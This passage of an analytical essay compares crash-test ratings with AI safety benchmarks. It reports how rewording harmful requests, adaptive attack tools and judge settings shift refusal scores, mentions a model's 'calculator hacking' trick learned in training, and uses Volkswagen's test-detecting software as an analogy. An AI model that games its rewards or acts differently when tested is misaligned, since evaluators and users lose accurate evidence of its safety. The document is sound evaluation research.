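Teoh and Lund also put all the rating's components into one model. Only the grade for the car's structure, which measures how far the side caves in, significantly predicted deaths. They concluded that dummy readings alone are not enough to judge side protection. This is a problem for the American star ratings, which include structure only through its effect on the dummies. A later analysis, which extended to 2016, used the test measurements instead of the grades. Mueller, an engineer at the institute, reports that lower measurements were associated with lower death risk, so improvements matter even when they don't change the grade.

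The institute's other results show smaller differences. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) covers a test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. A driver in a car rated Good was 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated Poor. The gap is probably smaller because the study counted all kinds of frontal crashes. Also, when the test began in 2012, nearly all new cars had a Good rating in the older frontal test, so even those rated Poor in the new test had reasonable frontal protection.

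### European stars and injury records

Sweden had too few deaths for Kahane's method. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, therefore counted severe injuries as well as deaths, using police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. They compared how often drivers of cars with a given number of stars were badly hurt with how often drivers of the cars they hit were:

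R = (x1 + x2) / (x1 + x3)

Here x1 is the number of crashes that badly hurt both drivers, x2 the number that badly hurt only the driver of the rated car, and x3 the number that badly hurt only the other driver. For two-star cars the counts were 55, 80 and 91, so R is (55 + 80)/(55 + 91), or 0.92. For three-star cars they were 68, 59 and 140, so R is 0.61. The other cars are a sample of everything on the road, so the ratios for different star ratings can be compared.

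Lie and Tingvall report that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or none, but that figure matches their results before they corrected for weight. The three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average and the two-star cars only 1,260 kg, and heavier cars fare better against other traffic. After the full correction, which makes the cars comparable in the way a barrier test does, the ratios are 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four. Three-star cars are then 16 percent safer than two-star cars, and four-star cars 21 percent safer. The four-star result comes from only 59 crashes.

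In older cars, Euro NCAP star ratings did not predict minor injuries. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, found that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12 percent for each extra star, but the risk of any injury did not fall. The risk of death or long-term disability fell by only 7 percent per star. A likely reason is whiplash, which counts as a minor injury but can disable people for years, and which the tests of that time did not cover. Swedish records for newer cars, up to those launched in 2015–18, show fewer injuries of every severity in cars with more stars.

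A German study of frontal collisions, *Paired Comparison Study*, found that the driver of a high-rated car had a 70 percent chance of being less badly hurt than the driver of a low-rated one. This is a much weaker result than the institute's 70 percent, because the drivers of two equally good cars would each have a 50 percent chance. The cars' relative weight mattered more than their ratings.

Some of the evidence is less favourable. British crash investigators' records from 1996 to 2008 include 1,259 drivers and front passengers in frontal crashes much like the Euro NCAP test. Their cars' ratings had no statistically significant relationship with death or serious injury. Drivers of cars in a worse category had 0.8 times the odds of head injury of those in the best one, although the ratings would suggest higher odds. But the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1, so the data are also compatible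 with drivers of the worse cars having twice the odds. The British comparison relied on statistical adjustment, whereas the Swedish one compared two cars in the same crash. It also looked at separate body regions as well as the overall outcome. The British results are a reason to doubt that the ratings predict injury precisely, but they don't show that the ratings fail to predict it.

### Weight

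The frontal barrier test stands in for a head-on crash between identical cars. If the weights differ, the heavier vehicle pushes the lighter one backwards. A car's change in speed is

Δv = v × M / (m + M)

where v is the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other, m is the weight of the car and M is the weight of the vehicle it hits. A 1,200 kg car that meets a 2,400 kg pickup, with both at 35 mph, changes speed by 70 × 2,400/3,600, or 47 mph. The pickup changes speed by 23 mph. In terms of energy, the small car goes through a crash about 78 percent more violent than its test, while the pickup's crash is less than half as violent.

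In Swedish crash data, Lie and Tingvall found that the driver's risk of injury changes by 7 percent for every 100 kg of car weight. An extra star lowers that risk by 12 percent, so a four-star car needs to weigh only about 190 kg more than a five-star car to cancel the difference, if the relationship holds at that level. The extra weight also raises the risk to the people in the other car.

Side ratings are easier to compare across car sizes because the same moving barrier hits every car. In the institute's newer side test, 4 of the first 11 small cars received Poor ratings. IIHS's *Small car performance is a mixed bag in new side crash test* (2022) quotes Mueller as saying that smaller, lower vehicles are at a disadvantage, so the side rating does reflect some of the danger of driving a small car.

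### Speed and angle

The American frontal test is much more severe than most real crashes. The car hits a barrier at 35 mph and bounces back a little, so its speed changes by about 39 mph. In US crash records from 1994 to 2015, frontal crashes with a change of 35 to 40 mph accounted for 0.33 percent of belted occupants and 8.6 percent of their severe injuries. Crashes with a change below 25 mph accounted for 46 percent of severe injuries because they were much more common.

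Engineers disagree about whether stiffer front ends do harm. A stiffer front keeps the engine and steering column away from the driver in a fast crash, but it also stops the car more abruptly in a slow one. Some American figures fit this worry. In the 35–40 mph range, the risk of severe injury to belted occupants fell from 14.1 percent in the 1988–91 records to 7.3 percent in those from 1994 to 2015, but below 30 mph the risk was higher in the later records. Over five decades of model years, the risk of serious injury to a belted driver in a frontal crash fell only from 1.66 to 1.39 percent.

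These figures are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem. The standard errors on the last two are about 0.35 percentage points each, so the risk could have halved without this being clear in the records. The crash speeds in these databases are also estimates based on damage to the car. Lie and Tingvall looked for the same trade-off in Sweden and did not find it. Cars with three or four stars did better at both ends of the range they could study, and their drivers faced the same risk at a change in speed about 12 percent larger. Their method couldn't cover very mild crashes, though, so the question remains open for those. The 2026 European scheme has added frontal tests at both low and high severity, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

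The impact angle is just as artificial. A car that hits a wall squarely absorbs energy with its whole front, but one that clips a tree with its corner may not. The institute created its small overlap test because people were still dying in frontal crashes of cars with Good ratings. SAFER (2019), a Swedish vehicle-safety research centre, describes oblique frontal collisions as another weak spot and reports that researchers at Chalmers University developed a new shoulder for the dummy.

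A single crash is also a noisy measurement. In the early 1980s, three laboratories crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations, built one after another, for NHTSA under the same conditions. The driver's HIC15 averaged 445 with a standard deviation of 117. On the head injury curve that NHTSA adopted in 2008, the average corresponds to a 3.4 percent risk, and readings one standard deviation below and above it correspond to 1.2 and 6.5 percent. Five stars require a combined risk below 10 percent, so chance alone could have lowered a car's rating by a star. Newer cars have much lower head readings, so the same relative scatter would matter less for them.

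### The people in the car

Real drivers vary far more than dummies do. In the institute's side-crash study, drivers 65 and over were about twice as likely to die as those aged 30 to 64, a difference the ratings don't show. The evidence on sex is harder to interpret. The German study found that men had nearly half the injury risk of women in frontal collisions, but Teoh and Lund found that men were about 50 percent more likely than women to die in a left-side crash. That may be because men's side crashes are more violent. The German figure is the cleaner comparison because both drivers were in the same collision.

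The dummies in the rating tests wear belts, as did all the drivers in Kahane's sample. But 35 percent of the seriously injured drivers of 2010–21 models in frontal crashes in the United States were unbelted. The ratings may also be related to unbelted drivers' risk, but the studies of belted drivers can't show whether they are.

Back-seat passengers have been missing from many of the tests and from the validation studies. Kahane and the Swedish researchers studied only drivers. Teoh and Lund also limited their main analysis to drivers, because the national crash sample has little information on anyone else. They separately compared deaths per registered vehicle for everyone in an outside seat, and found that the rate in struck-side crashes was 68 percent lower for Good cars than for Poor ones. When they removed the rear dummy from the ratings, many cars moved up from Poor to Marginal, so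 the back seat had often been the worst-protected place in these cars.

### Physics and the record of deaths

A test at one speed, with a few dummies, can still be informative because the same mechanics apply in every crash. The car has to lose its kinetic energy, and its occupants are safer if the front crumples, the cabin keeps its shape and the belt spreads the load. A cabin that collapses in the laboratory is therefore likely to collapse in crashes the test doesn't copy. The injury curves also connect test results to human injury, since they come from experiments on bodies and, for the chest, from a check against real crashes.

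The public record of deaths matters most for testing whether crash-test ratings predict real-world safety. NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System is a census of fatal crashes on US public roads. It includes part of each vehicle's identification number, which researchers can use to identify the exact model and year and look up its test results. People outside the agency can therefore check the ratings, and both critics and supporters of NCAP have used federal crash data. The record also provides a clear and undisputed measure of failure, whether a driver died.

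The crash record has to be large. The Swedish study included only 20 drivers killed in cars with a Euro NCAP score, and Lie and Tingvall suggested that European countries merge their data so researchers could study individual models. European Commission (2018) says effective vehicle safety design depends partly on regular monitoring of real-world performance.

Testers can also use crash records to find where a rating is no longer demanding enough. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts* (Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) examined crashes that seriously injured people in cars with Good side ratings. By then 93 percent of new models had that rating, yet side impacts still caused about a quarter of occupant deaths. The institute's original barrier weighed 3,300 pounds and struck at 31 mph. Valinsky reports in *Small SUVs struggle in new crash test* that in 2021 the institute introduced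 a 4,180-pound barrier that strikes at 37 mph, with about 80 percent more energy, and is closer to a modern midsize SUV. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested with it was rated Good.

Checking crash-test ratings against real-world deaths is slow, because enough people have to crash in the rated cars first. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its side ratings in 2003 and published its study comparing them with driver deaths in 2011. It introduced the small overlap test in 2012, and the corresponding study followed in 2023.

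## What AI safety tests capture and what they miss

Crash tests can predict how a car will perform in other crashes because engineers know a good deal about what determines the outcome. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing has no such basis, so the comparison with crash tests fails. According to the paper, a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because theory ties the result to speed, acceleration and the car's construction. But nobody knows which variables determine a language model's answer. The model learns billions of statistical associations from its training data, and some are shortcuts that work on test questions but fail elsewhere.

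They criticize regulation, in particular the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which they read as relying on tests before release. They would rather require a human expert in the loop for high-risk uses and clear warnings for the rest. Their argument applies less strongly to ratings, because a legal pass has to remain valid after the product goes on sale, while a rating is useful if it puts products in roughly the right order.

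### The same request in different words

To show how fragile test scores are, Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 requests from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. They chose ten from each of 16 categories, such as self-harm and drug smuggling. Software presented each request in 20 ways, changing the introductory sentence, capitalization or punctuation but not the request itself. Eleven models received every version, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal. Llama 3 8B refused a question about suicide methods after one introduction but answered it after another that meant the same thing.

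For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the 20 versions, equivalent to 8 of the 160 answers changing from refusal to full compliance. For Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20 points, equivalent to 32 answers.

The gap between the best and worst of 20 scores overstates the typical variation. If the scores scatter at random around an average, the extremes will usually be almost four standard deviations apart, so a 5-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over one point. Stanovsky and colleagues also report no control runs with the wording held fixed, so some of the spread may come from the models' ordinary randomness. The models are old and mostly small. The largest is Llama 3.3 70B, and none is a leading commercial chatbot.

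In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on larger commercial models, though not the newest ones. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Claude judged the answers, and its verdicts closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 185.

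| Model | Unsafe answers, standard wording | Unsafe answers, worst single wording | Requests unsafe in at least one of the five wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Between 5 and 13 percent of the requests drew a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in another. To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues sent each request in its standard wording to two of the models five times, with randomness set to the minimum. The answers often differed in phrasing, but the verdict stayed the same for all 370 requests.

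Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing one wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. This is true for a user who tries several wordings and needs only one to work, but not for the average request. Of the 20 combinations of model and rewording, 11 had a lower unsafe rate than the standard wording, 2 had the same rate and 7 had a higher one, and only one increase was statistically significant. An AILuminate grade is based on an average rate, so rewording the prompts might change it less than the paper's conclusion suggests. But a parent could learn little from the grade about a teenager who keeps rewording a request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which refused more than 94 percent of reworded prompts, although about a third of the original prompts got through in at least one variation.

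The effect also occurs with harmless questions. When Zhou and colleagues reworded them, the models refused 6 to 18 percent of those they had answered in the standard wording.

More recent models seem steadier, but rewording still affects them. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Claude models behaved consistently across paraphrases 87 to 89 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 75 percent. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the collection that Stanovsky and colleagues used, tested 14 models on rewritten prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.06 on average, but by about 0.2 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Among the 12 models that answered for themselves, Kimi K2 dropped from second on the old English prompts to seventh on the new ones. A comparative rating based on the old prompts would have misled a buyer who chose Kimi K2 for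 its high rank.

How responses are judged may matter as much as the prompts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one AI judge 12 versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the judge rated between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Across the six models tested, the average swing was 13.4 percentage points, and simple rewording of the instructions could account for 10.8 of them. Under the cut-offs MLCommons published with its jailbreak results, 13.3 percent is Good and 37.5 percent is Fair, although a stricter judge would also rate more of the reference model's responses harmful.

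### What a clean result can prove

Crash results don't transfer as freely as Stanovsky and colleagues imply. Their example keeps the type of crash the same and lowers the speed. Some cars with Good side ratings did terribly against a pole, and the dispute over stiff front ends casts doubt on whether results transfer even to lower speeds.

Confidence in crash ratings comes from outcomes as well as theory. Kahane could only guess why thigh readings predicted drivers' deaths so well, but the correlation was still informative. An AI test could in principle earn trust in the same way, by predicting harm, even if researchers couldn't fully explain why its results did so.

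Testers can also put limits on a failure rate without understanding its cause. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of some population of prompts. The chance that 299 prompts drawn at random from it produce no harmful answer is

0.99^299 = 0.0495

so a tester who sees none in 299 can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean results is about 3/n. A chatbot with no violations in AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would have a rate below about 0.025 percent on prompts of that kind, if the judge made no mistakes.

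Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out where this stops being useful. She compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. After n clean results, the odds on the higher rate change by a factor of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A tester may want to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 percent, 138 prompts with no harmful answers halve the odds in its favor, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run through AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, multiplies the odds by only 0.77. A tester who thought the two rates equally likely would go from 50 percent belief in the higher one to 44 percent. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, or 14 harmful answers per million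 such requests. Kaur argues that a larger benchmark would not settle the question if help with biological or nuclear weapons were that rare, but doesn't claim that it is.

Random variation between answers is a smaller problem, because testers can repeat each prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for 92.5 percent of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates settle after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a test set to as many as a thousand times more queries, but it assumes that later queries resemble those in the test set.

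The argument of Stanovsky and colleagues still applies to that assumption. Statistical limits apply to the population the prompts came from, and contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts, so the mathematics doesn't extend the result to what real users type. Speed gives engineers at least one scale for reasoning from a car's crash test to milder crashes of the same kind. Chatbot requests have no known equivalent, so wording that seems milder can be more dangerous. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one altered form of the prompts cut harmful answers from 12 percent to 0.3 percent in Google's Gemma 2 9B but raised them from 91 to 99 percent in Mistral 7B.

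Their experiment contains no data from after release, so it can't establish their larger claim that benchmark performance does not indicate how a model behaves once released. It does show that a score depends on details that shouldn't matter, and on this evidence a gap of a few points between two models means little. A model scoring 0.9 could still be safer in use than one scoring 0.2.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

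*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks against the practice of older safety fields. It finds that 81 percent test only for risks their makers already knew about, using triggers fixed in advance. Only 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure, and only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

The reviewers also object that 79 percent of the benchmarks reduce safety mainly to pass and fail rates, usually without a margin of error. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those justify their scale. NHTSA's stars have much the same weakness, but they start from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which Yu and colleagues recommend as a model.

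The third limitation is that benchmarks measure safety indirectly. A benchmark's makers choose a set of prompts to represent "safety", then reduce the answers to a refusal rate. Nobody has checked how toxicity scores relate to the harm users suffer, so halving a score may not halve the harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested whether a single trait, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, explains a model's results on HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests. Several traits predicted the models' responses far better than one, so two models with the same HarmBench score may have different strengths.

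Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark makers. Some would take little work, such as reporting uncertainty, recording the exact version of everything they test, and stating which risks they leave out, which only about a third now do. Others would take more, such as searching for unforeseen failures, grading severity on a justified scale, adding a safety margin as engineers do for bridges and machines, and revising the benchmark with the people it is meant to protect.

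One recommendation is close to what NHTSA did when it weighted each kind of crash by its share of injuries. Yu and colleagues would multiply a model's failure rate on a topic by how often real users raise that topic:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with topic shares from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results they print don't follow from their own formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their inputs:

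| Topic | Refusal rate | Share of conversations | Expected failures per 100,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are similar, but the expected number of failures differs by a factor of almost six. AILuminate's overall grade can't reflect this difference because it weights all topics equally. Frequency alone would also be a poor guide, because one failure about self-harm may be far worse than hundreds about sexual content. A useful grade would need to account for both frequency and severity, and severity is harder to measure.

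### Long conversations, agents and attackers

About two-thirds of the benchmarks in the review test a single request and a single answer, as AILuminate does, but real conversations are much longer. If a chatbot had a 1 percent chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, and the turns were independent, a 50-turn conversation would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one. In practice, each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so a teenager who has talked about despair for an hour may get different answers from one who has just logged in. Testing single requests can't show whether those answers are better or worse.

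An AI agent acts through tools, for example by ordering a test or changing a record, so it can take a dangerous action while its text looks harmless. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on responsible AI and found many benchmarks for bias and toxicity but few for failures of whole agent systems. One such benchmark, *HealthCraft* (2026), tests models in a simulated emergency department, where Claude Opus 4.6 missed at least one safety-critical requirement in 27.5 percent of trials and GPT-5.4 in 34 percent.

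Claude passed a task outright in 24.8 percent of trials. If every trial had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed three in a row about 1.5 percent of the time, but it did so on 13.8 percent of tasks. Evidently, it passed some tasks and failed others fairly consistently. Running more trials of the same tasks would therefore do little to predict how Claude would handle a patient whose case wasn't in the set.

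Some people deliberately try to make AI systems fail, a problem that crash testers don't face. The company PRISM Eval built a tool for AILuminate that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to a model's answers. Ghosh and colleagues report that in a preliminary analysis, the tool's prompts went from 8 to 78 percent effective in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system often did worse against another, so a fixed list of attacks could favour companies that had prepared for those attacks.

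Adaptive attacks make it hard to compare models fairly, but they can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones. One failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed benchmark on a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If an attack succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Companies and testers usually publish only the success rate against the model they tested, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

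### Which product, and on which day

In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 in every reported category because the companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are accurate for the service that was tested, but they are not evidence of how either model would answer if a request got past the filter, or if another company built a product on the model with different filtering. A buyer needs to know whether the test covered the model alone or the whole product. For ChatGPT for Teens, a buyer would also need to know how long the accounts had been linked, because the parental alerts depended on it.

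Updates can also make an AI safety grade out of date. A car model stays mostly the same until its maker redesigns it, and the owner of a five-star car keeps the structure that earned the stars. An AI company can change its product for every user overnight, sometimes without changing the product's name. It may replace or retrain the model, adjust a filter, or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation).

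In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Some of this variation may come from changes in what people asked, and the effects of system-prompt edits weren't separated from other causes. Whatever the cause, if a product's failure rate moves that much between launches, a grade based on launch-day tests won't reliably describe the product people use later.

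Yu and colleagues want testers to record the access point, the date, the settings and, where possible, a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file. These records make a test repeatable, but they don't help a parent whose child is using whatever version is live today. Testers could give each grade an expiry date and rerun the same private prompts after every announced update. This would be far cheaper than crashing another car because the judging is mostly automatic, but it relies on companies announcing their updates. A commentary on US policy in Fortune (2026) argues for treating tests before release as a baseline and basing oversight on continuous, independent assessment of real-world behaviour.

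### The missing link to harm

No study seems to have tested AI safety grades against actual harm, as Kahane tested NCAP ratings. Such a study would count the people harmed by each of a set of AI products with published safety scores and check whether the better-scoring products harmed fewer. Without one, we don't know whether the grades predict harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" and concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. However, that study does not establish whether the higher-scoring models were safer.

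Williams and colleagues have come closest to a validation study, though they measure misbehaviour in conversations rather than harm to people. They take real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. After release, they count the same failures in real use and compare the results.

With new models, OpenAI publishes results from a more traditional safety test called "Challenging Prompts", which uses requests that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The simulated conversations predicted it correctly 92 percent of the time. The comparison covers three releases and seemingly about nine kinds of disallowed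 content, so it can't include many more than 27 cases. It is still the most direct evidence so far that a test built from hard prompts can be a poor guide to what users will encounter.

The new method also has weaknesses. Its predicted rates correlated strongly with the real ones (r = 0.91), but if some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, any forecast that roughly reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a trick the model had picked up in training, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers also work for the company whose product they tested, and they relied on its private records. However, they found that conversations from the public WildChat dataset gave weaker but still informative forecasts, so outside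 graders could try something similar.

Yu and colleagues use a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health to try to estimate how much harm chatbot failures could do. They combine failure rates with estimates of how many American teenagers use each chatbot for mental health advice and how often teenagers attempt suicide. For suicide attempts, the estimated "potential-harm burden" of GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, though both models fell below the benchmark's standard in 12.5 percent of cases. The difference arises because ChatGPT has many more users, with an estimated 46,200 such conversations a month against Claude's 2,300. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so a parent choosing between them would have slightly more reason to worry about Claude. Yu and colleagues state that they estimated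 exposure and did not count anyone who was harmed.

A validation study would need an AI equivalent of NHTSA's census of fatal crashes. Each record would have to identify the product, the version and the settings in use at the time. Companies would also have to disclose how many people used each version and for how long. Lawsuits and press reports can show that someone was hurt, but researchers can't calculate a rate of harm without also knowing how many conversations were uneventful.

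The number of injury records needn't be enormous. Suppose one chatbot seriously injures one user in a million each year and a better-graded one injures half as many. A study would need about 68 recorded injuries, roughly 45 from the first chatbot and 23 from the second, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That would take about 45 million users of each product over a year. Only the largest services have that many, so smaller products would have to be grouped by grade, as Kahane grouped his cars.

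Deciding whether a chatbot caused a harm would be harder than collecting the records. When someone who confided in a chatbot dies by suicide, investigators have to ask what would have happened without it. Comparisons between products may also be biased, because lonely or ill people may prefer certain ones. Companies could remove much of that bias by releasing an update to a randomly chosen half of their users before the rest, and reporting serious incidents in both halves to an outside body. The version with the better safety score should then have fewer incidents.

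## How carmakers respond to the tests, and how the tests change in reply

A carmaker that wants a better crash rating can make its car safer in all kinds of crashes. It can also design to the test, strengthening only the parts of the car that the test measures. Or it can deceive the tester, for example by making the tested car behave differently from the cars people drive. All three raise the score, so they can't be told apart by scores alone. To tell them apart for one of its own ratings, IIHS crashed cars on the side it didn't normally test.

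### The small overlap test and the passenger's side

Most cars absorb a frontal crash mainly with two long steel rails that run forward from the cabin on either side of the engine. In the insurers' older moderate overlap test, the barrier covers 40 percent of the car's width, and the rail on that side takes much of the load. In the small overlap test, introduced in 2012, the barrier covers only the outer 25 percent, or 45 cm on a car 1.8 metres wide. The rail sits further in, so the barrier passes outside it and drives the front wheel back towards the footwell. The cabin has to withstand the crash with little help from the parts designed to crumple.

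IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the small overlap test began, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a Good rating. The most common change was a stronger occupant compartment, which sometimes took only a different material or parts a few millimetres thicker. The institute's later study of frontal deaths suggests that drivers benefited.

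But IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. In 2014, more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States. To see how well the new structures protected passengers in that seat, the institute crashed seven small SUVs on the right side at the same 40 mph. All seven had Good driver-side ratings. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushes the structure into the cabin.

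| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Passenger side compared with driver's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Looked the same, slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Looked the same, almost identical structural performance |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Looked the same, slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, substantially more intrusion |
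| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened in the crash, which could let a passenger be thrown out. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely.

Toyota did not dispute the finding. In Meier (2016), *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, the company told Cars.com that it had not waited to re-engineer both sides and "took immediate steps to enhance performance on the driver's side". David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged this as a short-term step if it got improvements to more drivers sooner. So Toyota was partly following the tester's advice, and helping drivers first is defensible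 because they are in the car on every trip. But a buyer who saw a Good rating could not have known that the passenger might have much less protection.

The strongest evidence that carmakers design to the test comes from another pair of crashes, in which IIHS ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both would have earned a Good. Mueller, who led the study, explained that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on what is the passenger side in the US. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and nobody routinely ran it on the passenger side, where the RAV4 protected its passenger badly.

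The trial supports different conclusions about different vehicles. Designing to the test is the obvious explanation for the RAV4 and the Rogue, and IIHS thinks the Forester and the CX-5 probably also had hidden reinforcement on the driver's side only. But each of the seven results comes from a single crash, and IIHS says the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation. Cars are also slightly asymmetrical to begin with, since the supports for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. The Encore missed a Good rating because the dummy's head slid between two air bags. The trial doesn't suggest that passengers were worse off than before, and their side most likely kept the older design.

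The Tucson is the best example of general improvement. The previous version was rated Poor in the small overlap test but Good in the other crash tests, and Hyundai fixed this with a complete redesign that protected both front seats. A redesign takes longer than reinforcing a corner. Toyota said it was making the same change with its new platforms (underbodies shared by several models), beginning with the 2016 Prius.

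After the trial, IIHS warned that it might add passenger-side ratings. The first ones appeared in 2017 and covered 13 midsize cars. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* lists ten as Good, including the new Toyota Camry, one as Acceptable and two as Marginal. None had a structure rated Marginal or Poor. In the two Marginal cars, the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the dummy's head slid off the air bag and hit the dashboard. The earlier vehicles were small SUVs, so the two sets of results can't show exactly how much carmakers had improved.

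Mueller did think that some of them had been "paying attention". Many of the 13 had better passenger air bags, which seemed designed both for the new test and for an oblique crash test that the government was considering. The prospect of the government's test may therefore have made some cars safer. The oblique test still isn't part of the star ratings, and NHTSA's *NCAP roadmap* lists it as a potential update.

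### Volkswagen and Daihatsu

A RAV4 with a reinforced left corner behaves the same way whether it hits a laboratory barrier or a tree, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. To certify a car's emissions, a laboratory runs it on rollers through the same published sequence of speeds every time, and nobody turns the steering wheel.

In a September 2015 notice, the US Environmental Protection Agency described how Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test. The engine computer monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched the test, the car ran its emission controls fully and met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the software switched to a different setting, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 482,000 cars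 in the United States had the software. Volkswagen later put the number worldwide at around 11 million.

Repeating the laboratory test could not have exposed Volkswagen's deception, because the cars passed it. Researchers at West Virginia University, who did not particularly suspect Volkswagen, put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, while a diesel BMW mostly stayed near or below it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted the deception after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

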